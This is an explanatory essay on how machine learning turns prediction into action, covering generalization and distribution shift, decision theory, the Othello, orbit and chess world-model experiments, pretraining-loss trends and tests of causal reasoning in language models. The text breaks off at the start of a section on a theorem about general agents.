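# Can Machine Learning Predict What People Want and How the World Will Change?

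## What does it mean to say that machine learning is prediction?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, translation software and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it. In nearly every case, the program learns to predict one thing from another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) uses "prediction" broadly, for any statement about what we do not know yet, so naming the animal in a photograph is a prediction, as is forecasting tomorrow's temperature.

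The idea is much older than computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used parish records from the city of Breslau to work out how many people were alive at each age, and then the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. He did this without a theory of why people die. The English king was then selling life annuities at fourteen times the annual payout whatever the buyer's age, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Halley's odds could be used to price annuities by age.

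Annuities are an easy case, though, because the seller needs to know only roughly when buyers will die and can ignore how the sale affects them. A system that drives a car or runs a company's accounts has to predict the effects of its own actions, how the world will change in the meantime, and what the people it works for want. People disagree about how much of this a system can learn from examples, and understanding how training works makes their disagreement easier to follow.

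### Learning from errors

A training example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat", or a patient's history with what happened to the patient. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. It produces a guess for each input, a loss function scores how far the guess is from the right answer, and the average of those scores over all the examples is the training error. Training means adjusting the numbers to reduce that average. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early machine of this kind, the Perceptron, in 1957. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each pixel by a coefficient, added up the results, and sorted the image into one of two classes depending on whether the sum was positive. After each mistake it corrected the coefficients slightly. Today's neural networks have far more coefficients and a more elaborate way of correcting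 them, but they follow much the same cycle of guessing and correcting.

A low training error proves little by itself, because a model can reach it by memorising the training examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exams but can't answer a new question. To detect this, researchers hold some examples back, train the model on the rest, and measure its error on the held-back examples.

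The lecture notes in Princeton University's *Statistical Learning* work through a made-up case. Researchers pick 200 of the town's 31,000 residents at random, fit a formula for body weight on 160 of them, and test it on the other 40:

weight = 50 + height + 0.1 × calories − 4 × hours of exercise

The squared error averages 100 on both groups, so a typical miss is about 10 pounds. Since the 40 test subjects were drawn at random from the town, their average error is a fair estimate of the error across the town, subject to sampling error, as in an opinion poll. It is no evidence about the residents of Timbuktu, and hardly any about Princeton residents over seven feet tall, who are too few to affect the average. And if gaining weight became fashionable and the whole town ate more and exercised less, the formula would not justify expecting them to gain weight, because it came from people who were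 living differently.

The training distribution is the range of cases the training data came from and how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the model is used on. An ordinary test set also comes from the training distribution, so a good test result is evidence only about that distribution. Some shifts can't be detected from the inputs, even in principle. If every label flipped, so that all cats now counted as dogs, the pictures would look the same as before. Most shifts are more mundane. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A model could easily have told the two groups apart, but this would have been useless for detecting the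 disease because the groups also differed in age, hormones, diet and much else. Holding out some of the samples for testing would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out healthy blood would have come from the same students.

A model's reported score can differ widely from its performance in use. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says the model's reported score was above 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. When outside researchers checked it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67 percent of those with sepsis and raised too many alarms about patients without it. The first figure measures how well the model ranks patients, and the second measures how many it misses at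 a chosen alarm level, so shift may not fully explain the gap.

A model sometimes works well outside its training distribution, but its test score gives no reason to expect that.

### Predicting text and predicting reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might follow. The lower the probability it gave to the token that did follow, the larger its loss. Researchers often report the result as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness what comes out of this one process, a predictor trained on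 a very large body of data. Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept for testing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated from those figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. The models are therefore quickly getting better at predicting the next token, at least on one company's code.

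Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned high reward become more likely. The idea goes back to the 1950s and had produced a capable checkers program by about 1959. Many versions also contain a predictor that estimates how much reward will follow from a given position or move. The method is distinctive because the system's behaviour determines which data it gets. A program that always plays the same opening gets no data on the others, so it has to use some of its moves for exploration, trying actions that look worse than the best it has found so far. AI companies commonly train one model with both methods, next-token prediction first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

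### What acting well requires

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing an action. For each action *a* that is available, take every outcome that might follow, multiply its probability by its value, and add up the products. Then choose the action with the largest sum:

choose *a* to maximise Σ P(outcome | do(*a*)) × V(outcome)

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the rule in this form. The "do" marks an action the agent performs rather than a fact it observes. Pearl points out that without this distinction, people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

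The formula looks like one prediction and a valuation, but it takes three predictions to fill in. Let *s* stand for whatever the action leaves untouched, such as the weather or the other traffic on the road. The probability then splits:

P(outcome | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*s*) × P(outcome | *s*, do(*a*))

P(*s*) is a forecast of what will happen whatever the system does. The second factor is a prediction of what the action will do in those circumstances. In chess the rules fix V, but a system that works for people usually has to infer what they want from instructions, past choices or ratings, and that is a prediction about them. For example, an automated taxi deciding whether to change lanes might predict that the car behind will draw level in two seconds whatever the taxi does. It also has to predict how far left turning the wheel will move it, and whether the passenger would prefer a late arrival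 to a lurch. A mistake in any one of these predictions can lead to a bad choice, however good the other two are.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

The economics paper *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, gives two toy examples. One person sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A study of rain could help both, but the first person needs only a prediction of whether it will rain, while the second needs to know whether the dance would cause rain.

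If getting soaked would reduce someone's comfort by 10 units and carrying an umbrella would reduce it by 1, they need only a forecast to decide whether to take the umbrella. When the chance of rain is 30 percent, they would lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average by leaving it at home and 1 unit for certain by taking it, so they should take it. The same is true whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent.

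Now suppose that rain would be worth 100 to the farmer and that the dance costs 5. Without the dance, the farmer can expect 0.3 × 100 = 30. With it, the farmer can expect 100 times the chance of rain *after a dance*, minus 5. That comes to 25 if the dance does nothing, and 35 if it raises the chance of rain to 40 percent. The farmer breaks even if the dance raises the chance of rain by five percentage points. This threshold is the same whether the forecast is 10 percent or 60, so a better forecast of ordinary weather doesn't help the farmer decide whether to dance.

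Kleinberg and colleagues put this into one line of calculus, with X₀ for the action, Y for the rain and π for the payoff:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is what the action is worth at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The last factor is how much the action changes the rain. Umbrellas do not change the rain, so only the first term remains. For the dance, the first term is zero (or, in the numbers above, a flat fee of 5 whether or not it rains), so whether to dance depends on the last factor.

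The umbrella decision does involve predicting the result of an action, but everybody already knows that umbrellas keep people dry. According to Raji and colleagues, prediction is enough whenever the decision-maker knows how the decision changes the outcome. One can then use last year's weather records to calculate how well any umbrella policy would have worked, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

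Real decisions sometimes come close to this. Replacing a worn hip or knee helps patients only if they live long enough to recover, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on 65,395 operations under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to predict who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. On 32,695 held-out cases, 43.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of patients died in that window, against 4.2 percent of patients overall. (The paper's text gives 56 percent for the riskiest group, but only the 43.5 percent in its table fits the group's share of all such deaths.) In a simulation, they gave the operations of the riskiest 10 percent to other eligible patients at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and postpone surgery for 38,533 people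 who would have lived. Whether that is a good trade depends on V, which even an accurate forecast of mortality cannot determine.

### Is everything a prediction problem?

In *The Predictionist Viewpoint*, an early post on his blog, the machine learning researcher John Langford claims that "all problems can be rephrased as prediction problems". He reasons that any agent, human or machine, senses some things and has to predict which actions to take. His examples are Peter Stone, a fellow researcher who sometimes reacts to a soccer pass before anyone has made it, and drivers who stay safe by guessing what mistakes the drivers around them might make.

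This claim is hard to dispute if it is only about how problems can be phrased. The rule for choosing actions already uses predictions, and even the farmer's problem can be phrased as predicting whether it will rain with a dance and without one, then comparing the two. But rephrasing a problem does not produce the examples to learn from. The farmer needs records of days with and without dancing, and these will be misleading if people danced mainly when clouds were gathering. Somebody also has to list the possible actions and define success, and there has to be some reason to think that future cases will resemble the recorded ones.

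Unlike records of weather, records of actions leave out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions about jail, but concluded that such gains depend on specifying how much each outcome matters and on estimating without bias what other decisions would have led to. A machine learning system can learn the effects of other actions by trying them, which does little harm in checkers but can be unacceptable in a courtroom.

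### Stereotyped and open-ended situations

How well machine learning predicts therefore depends a good deal on how much of this material a situation provides. We call a situation stereotyped if it is a kind that recurs often, with many recorded examples, quick feedback and a simple measure of success. We call it open-ended if it lacks one or more of those features, so that past examples cover it poorly.

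Spam filtering is a highly repetitive task. Messages arrive by the million, and users mark the junk within hours, so the filter's error rate can be measured by counting its mistakes. A town council deciding whether its only hospital should merge with a larger one an hour away has a much less routine decision to make. Few towns have faced that choice, the effects take years to appear, and residents may disagree about what a good result would be, since some care most about the quality of surgery and others about the length of the drive.

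Most situations fall somewhere between these, with some of the features but not others. The joint-replacement problem has tens of thousands of records and a clear outcome, but the feedback takes a year. Driving is repetitive for hours, but then something rare can happen, such as a sofa falling off the lorry in front. Even spam filtering is less settled than it looks, because spammers study what gets through and write messages unlike any the filter has seen.

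## Does predicting text teach a model how the world works?

Predicting the next token is a task that always takes the same form. There are trillions of examples, and the right answer is always the next piece of the text. But people usually ask a language model about the things that text describes, such as whether a medicine is safe with alcohol or whether a shelf will hold forty books. A model that can only continue text convincingly might be unreliable on such questions, especially ones that nobody has written about.

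Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that today's language models lack a model of the world and instead imitate people, who have one. He thinks a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A child tries something, sees the result and adjusts, whereas a language model learns from records of what people did and doesn't change when something unexpected happens in a conversation.

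Patel replied that a system would have to build a model of the world to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text, and that language models have the best world models anyone has made. He also said that a language model will predict a user's response if asked, and that models working on a maths problem often drop a failing approach and try another. Sutton was not persuaded, because he thinks a prediction is real only if the system corrects it when it turns out wrong.

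Patel also argued, more modestly, that imitation may be a good place to start. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model trained on a lot of text gets some answers right from the start. By then, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is special because a system can compute what follows from mathematical assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. He also expects methods that learn from experience to overtake the methods built on human knowledge that researchers have become attached to, as has happened before.

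Sutton is right that an ordinary chatbot's coefficients stay fixed while people use it. His distinction between what people say and what happens is weaker, because people write down a lot of what happens. Training text includes weather records, match reports and the output of computer programs. Predicting the next word of ordinary prose can also require some knowledge of the world. A model that can work out the number of cups will predict the next word after "she poured two litres of tea into 250 ml cups and filled" better than one that can't. But a model might also get the number right because it has seen similar sentences, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it worked the number out.

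### A board inside the model

To tell these apart, researchers use small artificial worlds whose rules they know completely. In the best-known case, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, known as Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each transcript was only a list of up to 60 squares, and the model was never shown a board. Li's group then fitted a probe, a small formula that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal activity. The predictions were accurate, which suggests that the model was keeping track of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) sums up the debate that followed, in which two further groups also argued that the model uses this internal board to pick moves, while a third found that its picture of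 the game was fragmented.

Probes are hard to interpret because they can find information that the model never uses, and their results can depend on how the researcher describes the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore judged models by how they learn something new.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Anyone who learns from a few examples has to guess the rest, and the kind of guess a learner tends to make is its inductive bias. Suppose a physicist knows the force on a planet at a handful of points along its orbit. She will fill in the rest with Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance:

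F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Johannes Kepler could predict the motion of the planets very accurately without Newton's law of gravitation, because he had found that they move in ellipses. But he could not learn the forces from the ellipses alone. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on orbits would only learn to predict them, as Kepler did, or would also learn the forces behind them, as Newton did.

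Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

They then ran a test they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, in which every orbit was paired with a number calculated from the planet's position, velocity and mass. Each data set used a different simple formula. They fine-tuned, or trained a little further, a separate copy of the transformer on each data set and recorded its predictions for other orbits. If the transformer had learned to describe orbits as Newton did, each copy should have given nearly the same prediction for two planets in nearly the same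 physical state. Instead, the copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 solar systems. A symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, then looked for the law behind its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, including these two:

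F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

In the first formula, distance has no effect. The same program found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple model with access to the true masses and positions. The strange formulas probably indicate that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law, since symbolic regression returns some formula for any data.

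The test is arguably unfair, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the strength of the force on it can't be worked out from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the transformer two correct forces from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still the wrong law, although the force does at least weaken with distance.

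A version of the test for Othello gives a clue to what such models learn instead. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and measured two things:

R = P(same label | same board)

D = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

R and D are averages over 100 random labellings, rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The move the transformer rated most likely was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. The same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made it better at treating identical boards alike, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart. The trained model tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves as if they were the same, which a model can do without becoming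 less accurate at predicting the next move.

The transformer did badly on the strict test, but learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a good deal that carried over to a new task. After further training to judge which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, against 75.4 percent for a transformer that hadn't first learned to predict moves.

### Getting a transformer to encode forces

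In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to the form of the input. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Tokens start training with random internal codes, so at first nothing in the network indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, so it could hardly have learned a law that depends on accurate distances.

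They trained new transformers that took coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the past positions so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. When given 100 past positions, these models predicted orbits well, but they encoded the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account. Then the researchers limited the input to the two most recent positions. Two positions give the planet's velocity, but predicting the next position also requires knowing how much gravity will bend the planet's path, so the model has to compute something like the force. Probes recovered the forces from this model with a score of 0.999 out of 1, compared with about 0.9 for the model given 100 positions. When probes were used to recover the ellipses instead, the score was 0.998 for the model given 100 positions and about 0.9 for the model given two.

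The ellipse-fitting model also predicted better, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. That choice might matter if something knocked the planet off course, since the old ellipse would no longer apply. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model based on forces would work far outside its training data, but they did not test this.

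Their result shows that a transformer can encode forces, but it has some large caveats. People who already knew Newton's laws chose the two-position view, and every simulated sun pulled equally hard, so the models never had to handle different masses. The evidence also comes from probes, which have the same weakness here as in Othello. Whether a transformer would use the forces it encodes to answer a new question is still open.

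### Chess games chosen to cause mistakes

Another way to test whether a model has learned the rules is to search for positions where it breaks them. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on chess games, some made of random legal moves and others played by people or chess programs. They call a model sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest collections of games made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time.

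They then set an opponent against each model. The opponent always played the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, and in about 38 percent against a model trained on 16 million human games. The second figure rose to 86 percent when each game began with 60 random moves, which led to positions unlike those in human play. None of the 24 models was sound. Some also broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, even though the rules stayed the same.

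The experiment also casts some doubt on whether the models use an internal board to choose their moves. In one version, the opponent tried to distort the board that a probe could read from the model. When the models trained on the most games made an illegal move, the probe's board usually still showed that the move was illegal, so the information was present but did not determine the move. Balogh and Jelasity mostly read the last layer of each network, though, so they might have missed a model using the board in an earlier layer.

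Soundness is a demanding standard because a model fails it by making a single illegal move. A person following a game from a spoken list of moves would probably fail it too. The 97 percent is the failure rate against an opponent that looks for mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the model errs in normal play.

### From small models to frontier models

These transformers are tiny by current standards, with around 100 million adjustable numbers, and each was trained on only one kind of data. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, doesn't have to rediscover the law of gravity from orbits because its training data includes physics textbooks. It might still fail to apply the law when nobody mentions it.

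Vafa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. The masses don't change, so force times squared distance is the same throughout the orbit. A solver who thought of Newton's law could calculate every missing force from a single known value. Most of the models' answers were poor. This result is suggestive, but the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. It also wasn't the full test, which requires fine-tuning and would have been expensive to run on private models.

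*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) tracked simple skills during the training of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Different models learned the skills in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and usually managed a compound task only after its parts. Unrelated tricks would not obviously develop in such an orderly way, but learning simple skills in order is still far from learning a general model of the world.

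The small experiments show that near-perfect prediction in familiar cases does not reveal what a model has learned, and this is the lesson that most clearly applies to frontier models. The particular failures may not carry over, because a shortcut that works for every orbit in a simulation may fail on some of the far more varied text that a frontier model has to predict. Training would then push the model away from it.

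### The pretraining-loss record

Frontier models have become better at predicting text and much more capable at other things. Pachocki's figures show the improvement in prediction for OpenAI's models. He describes pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, as training a compressor. This is equivalent to training a predictor, because a program needs fewer bits to store a token if it assigned that token a high probability.

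Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows how to calculate log-perplexity, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, do the same for every other token in the test text, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token | preceding text)

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are average log losses per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for the last model. This looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability.

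However, models have also become more capable with almost no improvement in text prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there is little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from one larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must then have come from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not account for the reinforcement learning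 that follows.

This history supports Patel's modest point, since reinforcement learning on top of a text predictor has worked very well. It also partly supports Sutton, because for several years the main improvements came from training with rewards and hardly at all from better imitation.

The steep fall in loss that Cotra and Denain found from February 2026 onwards is harder to interpret. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and may have caught up by applying two years of research at once. The set of held-out code is also small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet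 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs, which a measure that scores one token at a time would miss.

A model's loss also doesn't show which abilities it has. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came up, but this would be almost no evidence about its other abilities.

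Sutton's claim and Patel's reply that predicting so much text requires a model of the world are both too strong, because accurate prediction neither guarantees nor rules out a general model. The orbit transformer learned from the motion of planets rather than from people and still did not learn Newton's law, so imitating people isn't the whole problem. The simulated planets were also never pushed, so even a perfect forecaster of their orbits would have had no practice at predicting the result of a push.

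## Is predicting what happens the same as predicting what an action will do?

Nobody chooses where a planet goes next, but people do choose who gets a medicine, and their reasons can distort what a model learns from the records. Suppose a hospital has seen 200 patients with the same disease, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors gave a new treatment mainly to the severe cases:

| | Treated | Recovered with treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
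|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

A model trained on these records would correctly predict that a treated patient is less likely to recover than an untreated one. An insurer who knows only that a customer had the treatment should use the 59 percent figure, but a doctor deciding whom to treat should not, because the treatment helped both mild and severe patients. Treated patients recovered less often overall only because four times as many of them were severe cases.

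To predict the result of treating everyone, the doctor should weight the two recovery rates by how common mild and severe cases are among all patients, not among those who got the treatment:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.575

Treating everyone instead of no one would therefore raise the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, even though the rate was 15 points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

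This calculation assumes two things that the table doesn't show: that the patients were already mild or severe cases when the doctors chose, and that nothing else affected both the choice and the recovery. Suppose instead that the doctors tossed a coin for each patient and graded severity a week later. Then the treatment would be the reason so many cases were severe, and giving it to everyone would lower the recovery rate from 74 percent to 59 percent. The same 200 records fit both explanations, so someone who has only the records can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms, and two million records in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

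### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what tends to occur together, such as how often treated patients recover. Doing covers interventions, such as how many patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. Imagining covers questions such as whether a patient who had the treatment and stayed ill would have recovered without it. Questions about interventions are usually about the future, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out, while those on the third level are about something that has already happened.

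Even a perfect experiment can leave questions at the third level unanswered. Half of the severe patients recover with treatment and 30 percent recover without it. The treatment may never harm anyone, in which case the severe patients who stayed ill with it would have stayed ill anyway. Or it might cure 50 percent of severe patients, all of whom would otherwise have stayed ill, and harm another 30 percent who would have recovered without it. In that case, 60 percent of the patients for whom it failed would have been better off without it. A clinical trial would find the same two recovery rates in both cases.

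Choosing an action requires only second-level answers, so the gap between the first and second levels matters more here than the gap between the second and third. The two hospital stories are an everyday example of that first gap. In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what interventions would do, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts.

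The theorem applies to learners who have only observations. Someone who also knows which things can influence which can sometimes calculate the effect of an action without trying it, as the doctor did above. People often have to do this because they can't simply experiment, as with jailing defendants. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of how stress in pregnant women affects the fetus.

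### Learning about causes from text

Pearl has argued that machine learning systems that only fit observed data must stay on the first level, whatever they are trained to optimise. If so, next-token prediction could never teach a model what actions do. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues in reply that a passive learner's data need not be purely observational. The report of a drug trial, for example, gives a language model experimental results, even though somebody else carried out the intervention.

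They also showed that a passive learner can pick up a method for finding causes and use it on causes that were absent from its training data. Their artificial worlds had five variables, A to E, which influenced one another in a pattern that changed from one episode to the next. An expert program set each variable in turn, watched how the others changed, and then used what it had found to push one variable as high as possible. A transformer learned only by imitating recordings of the expert, and D never affected E in those recordings, even indirectly. When the transformer acted for itself in worlds where D was the main influence on E, it ran the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. It needed the experiments, because watching the variables was not enough.

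Lampinen and colleagues then tried a similar task on Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token. One feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature it was. The prompt contained four worked examples, covering two of the three features. Chinchilla could also solve cases where the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

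These results show that passive training can lead to causal knowledge, but not that ordinary text is enough for difficult cases. The recordings came from an expert that experimented flawlessly, and the largest of the variable worlds had ten variables, only five of which mattered.

### Causal parrots

A language model might also answer causal questions by repeating what people have written. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a person can learn that altitude makes places colder by analysing measurements from many towns and mountains, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. Language models learn it by reading. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in Bareinboim's theorem, because the training data contains the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. They suspect that a model that gets a causal question right is repeating such a statement,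 and would repeat a false one just as readily.

Doctors also learn much of what they know about causes from reading, so learning from text can't be the whole objection. The important question is whether a model can work out a causal answer that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to test this with made-up problems, and the results depend heavily on how much of the problem the test sets up in advance.

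One popular test, CLadder, is a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions. Each describes some variables, how they influence one another and a few probabilities, and then asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Recent models regularly score over 90 percent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted from the questions the background conditions and the description of what influences what, which a formal solution requires. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

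The likely reason is that the questions contain shortcuts. In many of them, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, reached 87 percent after training on superficial features of the questions. CLadder's questions have been online for years, so language models may have learned the same shortcuts. On CounterBench, a newer test with a similar design, the frontier models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, no better than guessing. But the prompt required a one-word answer, so they might have done better if they could show their working.

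Some of the evidence that models use shortcuts is weaker than it looks. When Clarke and colleagues deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers treat this as evidence of shortcuts, but someone who knows that 90 percent of treated patients recovered, and not how many untreated patients did, can sensibly guess that the treatment helped.

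Other tests use questions about causes described in a passage. In *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro identified the causal relations in a passage with 93.5 percent accuracy, close to the human average of 95.8 percent. Questions about what would have happened if something had been different were harder. People got 91.0 percent right, while Qwen3-Next-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, got 72.5 percent.

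### Choosing the experiment

In all these tests, somebody else has already decided what to compare. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) made models decide for themselves. Each simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, had started to perform badly for a hidden reason. The model had about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so a model couldn't use what it had read about greenhouses to work out which control would help. The simulator then applied the model's recommended fix, which passed if it achieved at least 90 percent of the improvement possible with the best known fix. The model also had to explain the cause of the problem.

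OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 43 percent of the systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4 percent. Gemini scored 96 percent in a companion test where each question stated which effect to measure, so its low score on the first test did not come from trouble reading the result of an experiment.

Records of every experiment show that the two OpenAI models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90 percent of the time, but they tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half of their attempts. Once a model had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95 percent of the time. No model repaired more than 6 percent of the systems with two independent causes, or of the systems that needed different treatment for different subgroups.

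A short script ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the outcome and tested them in that order. It found a working fix in 51 percent of the systems, and GPT-6 Astra found one in 53 percent. GPT-6 Astra's score of 43 percent is lower because it also had to give the right explanation, which the script does poorly. Some failures came from poor record-keeping, since models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41 percent in its first run to 56 percent.

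The theory that models only parrot text they have read fits these systems poorly, because the models could not have read which control works. The best models find the working control by experiment, but only about as often as a script that any statistician could write.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Benchmarks test particular models, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves what must be true of any agent that is good enough at reaching goals, regardless of its design or training. The theorem assumes a simplified world.

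The world has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Given the same history and goal, it always takes the same action.

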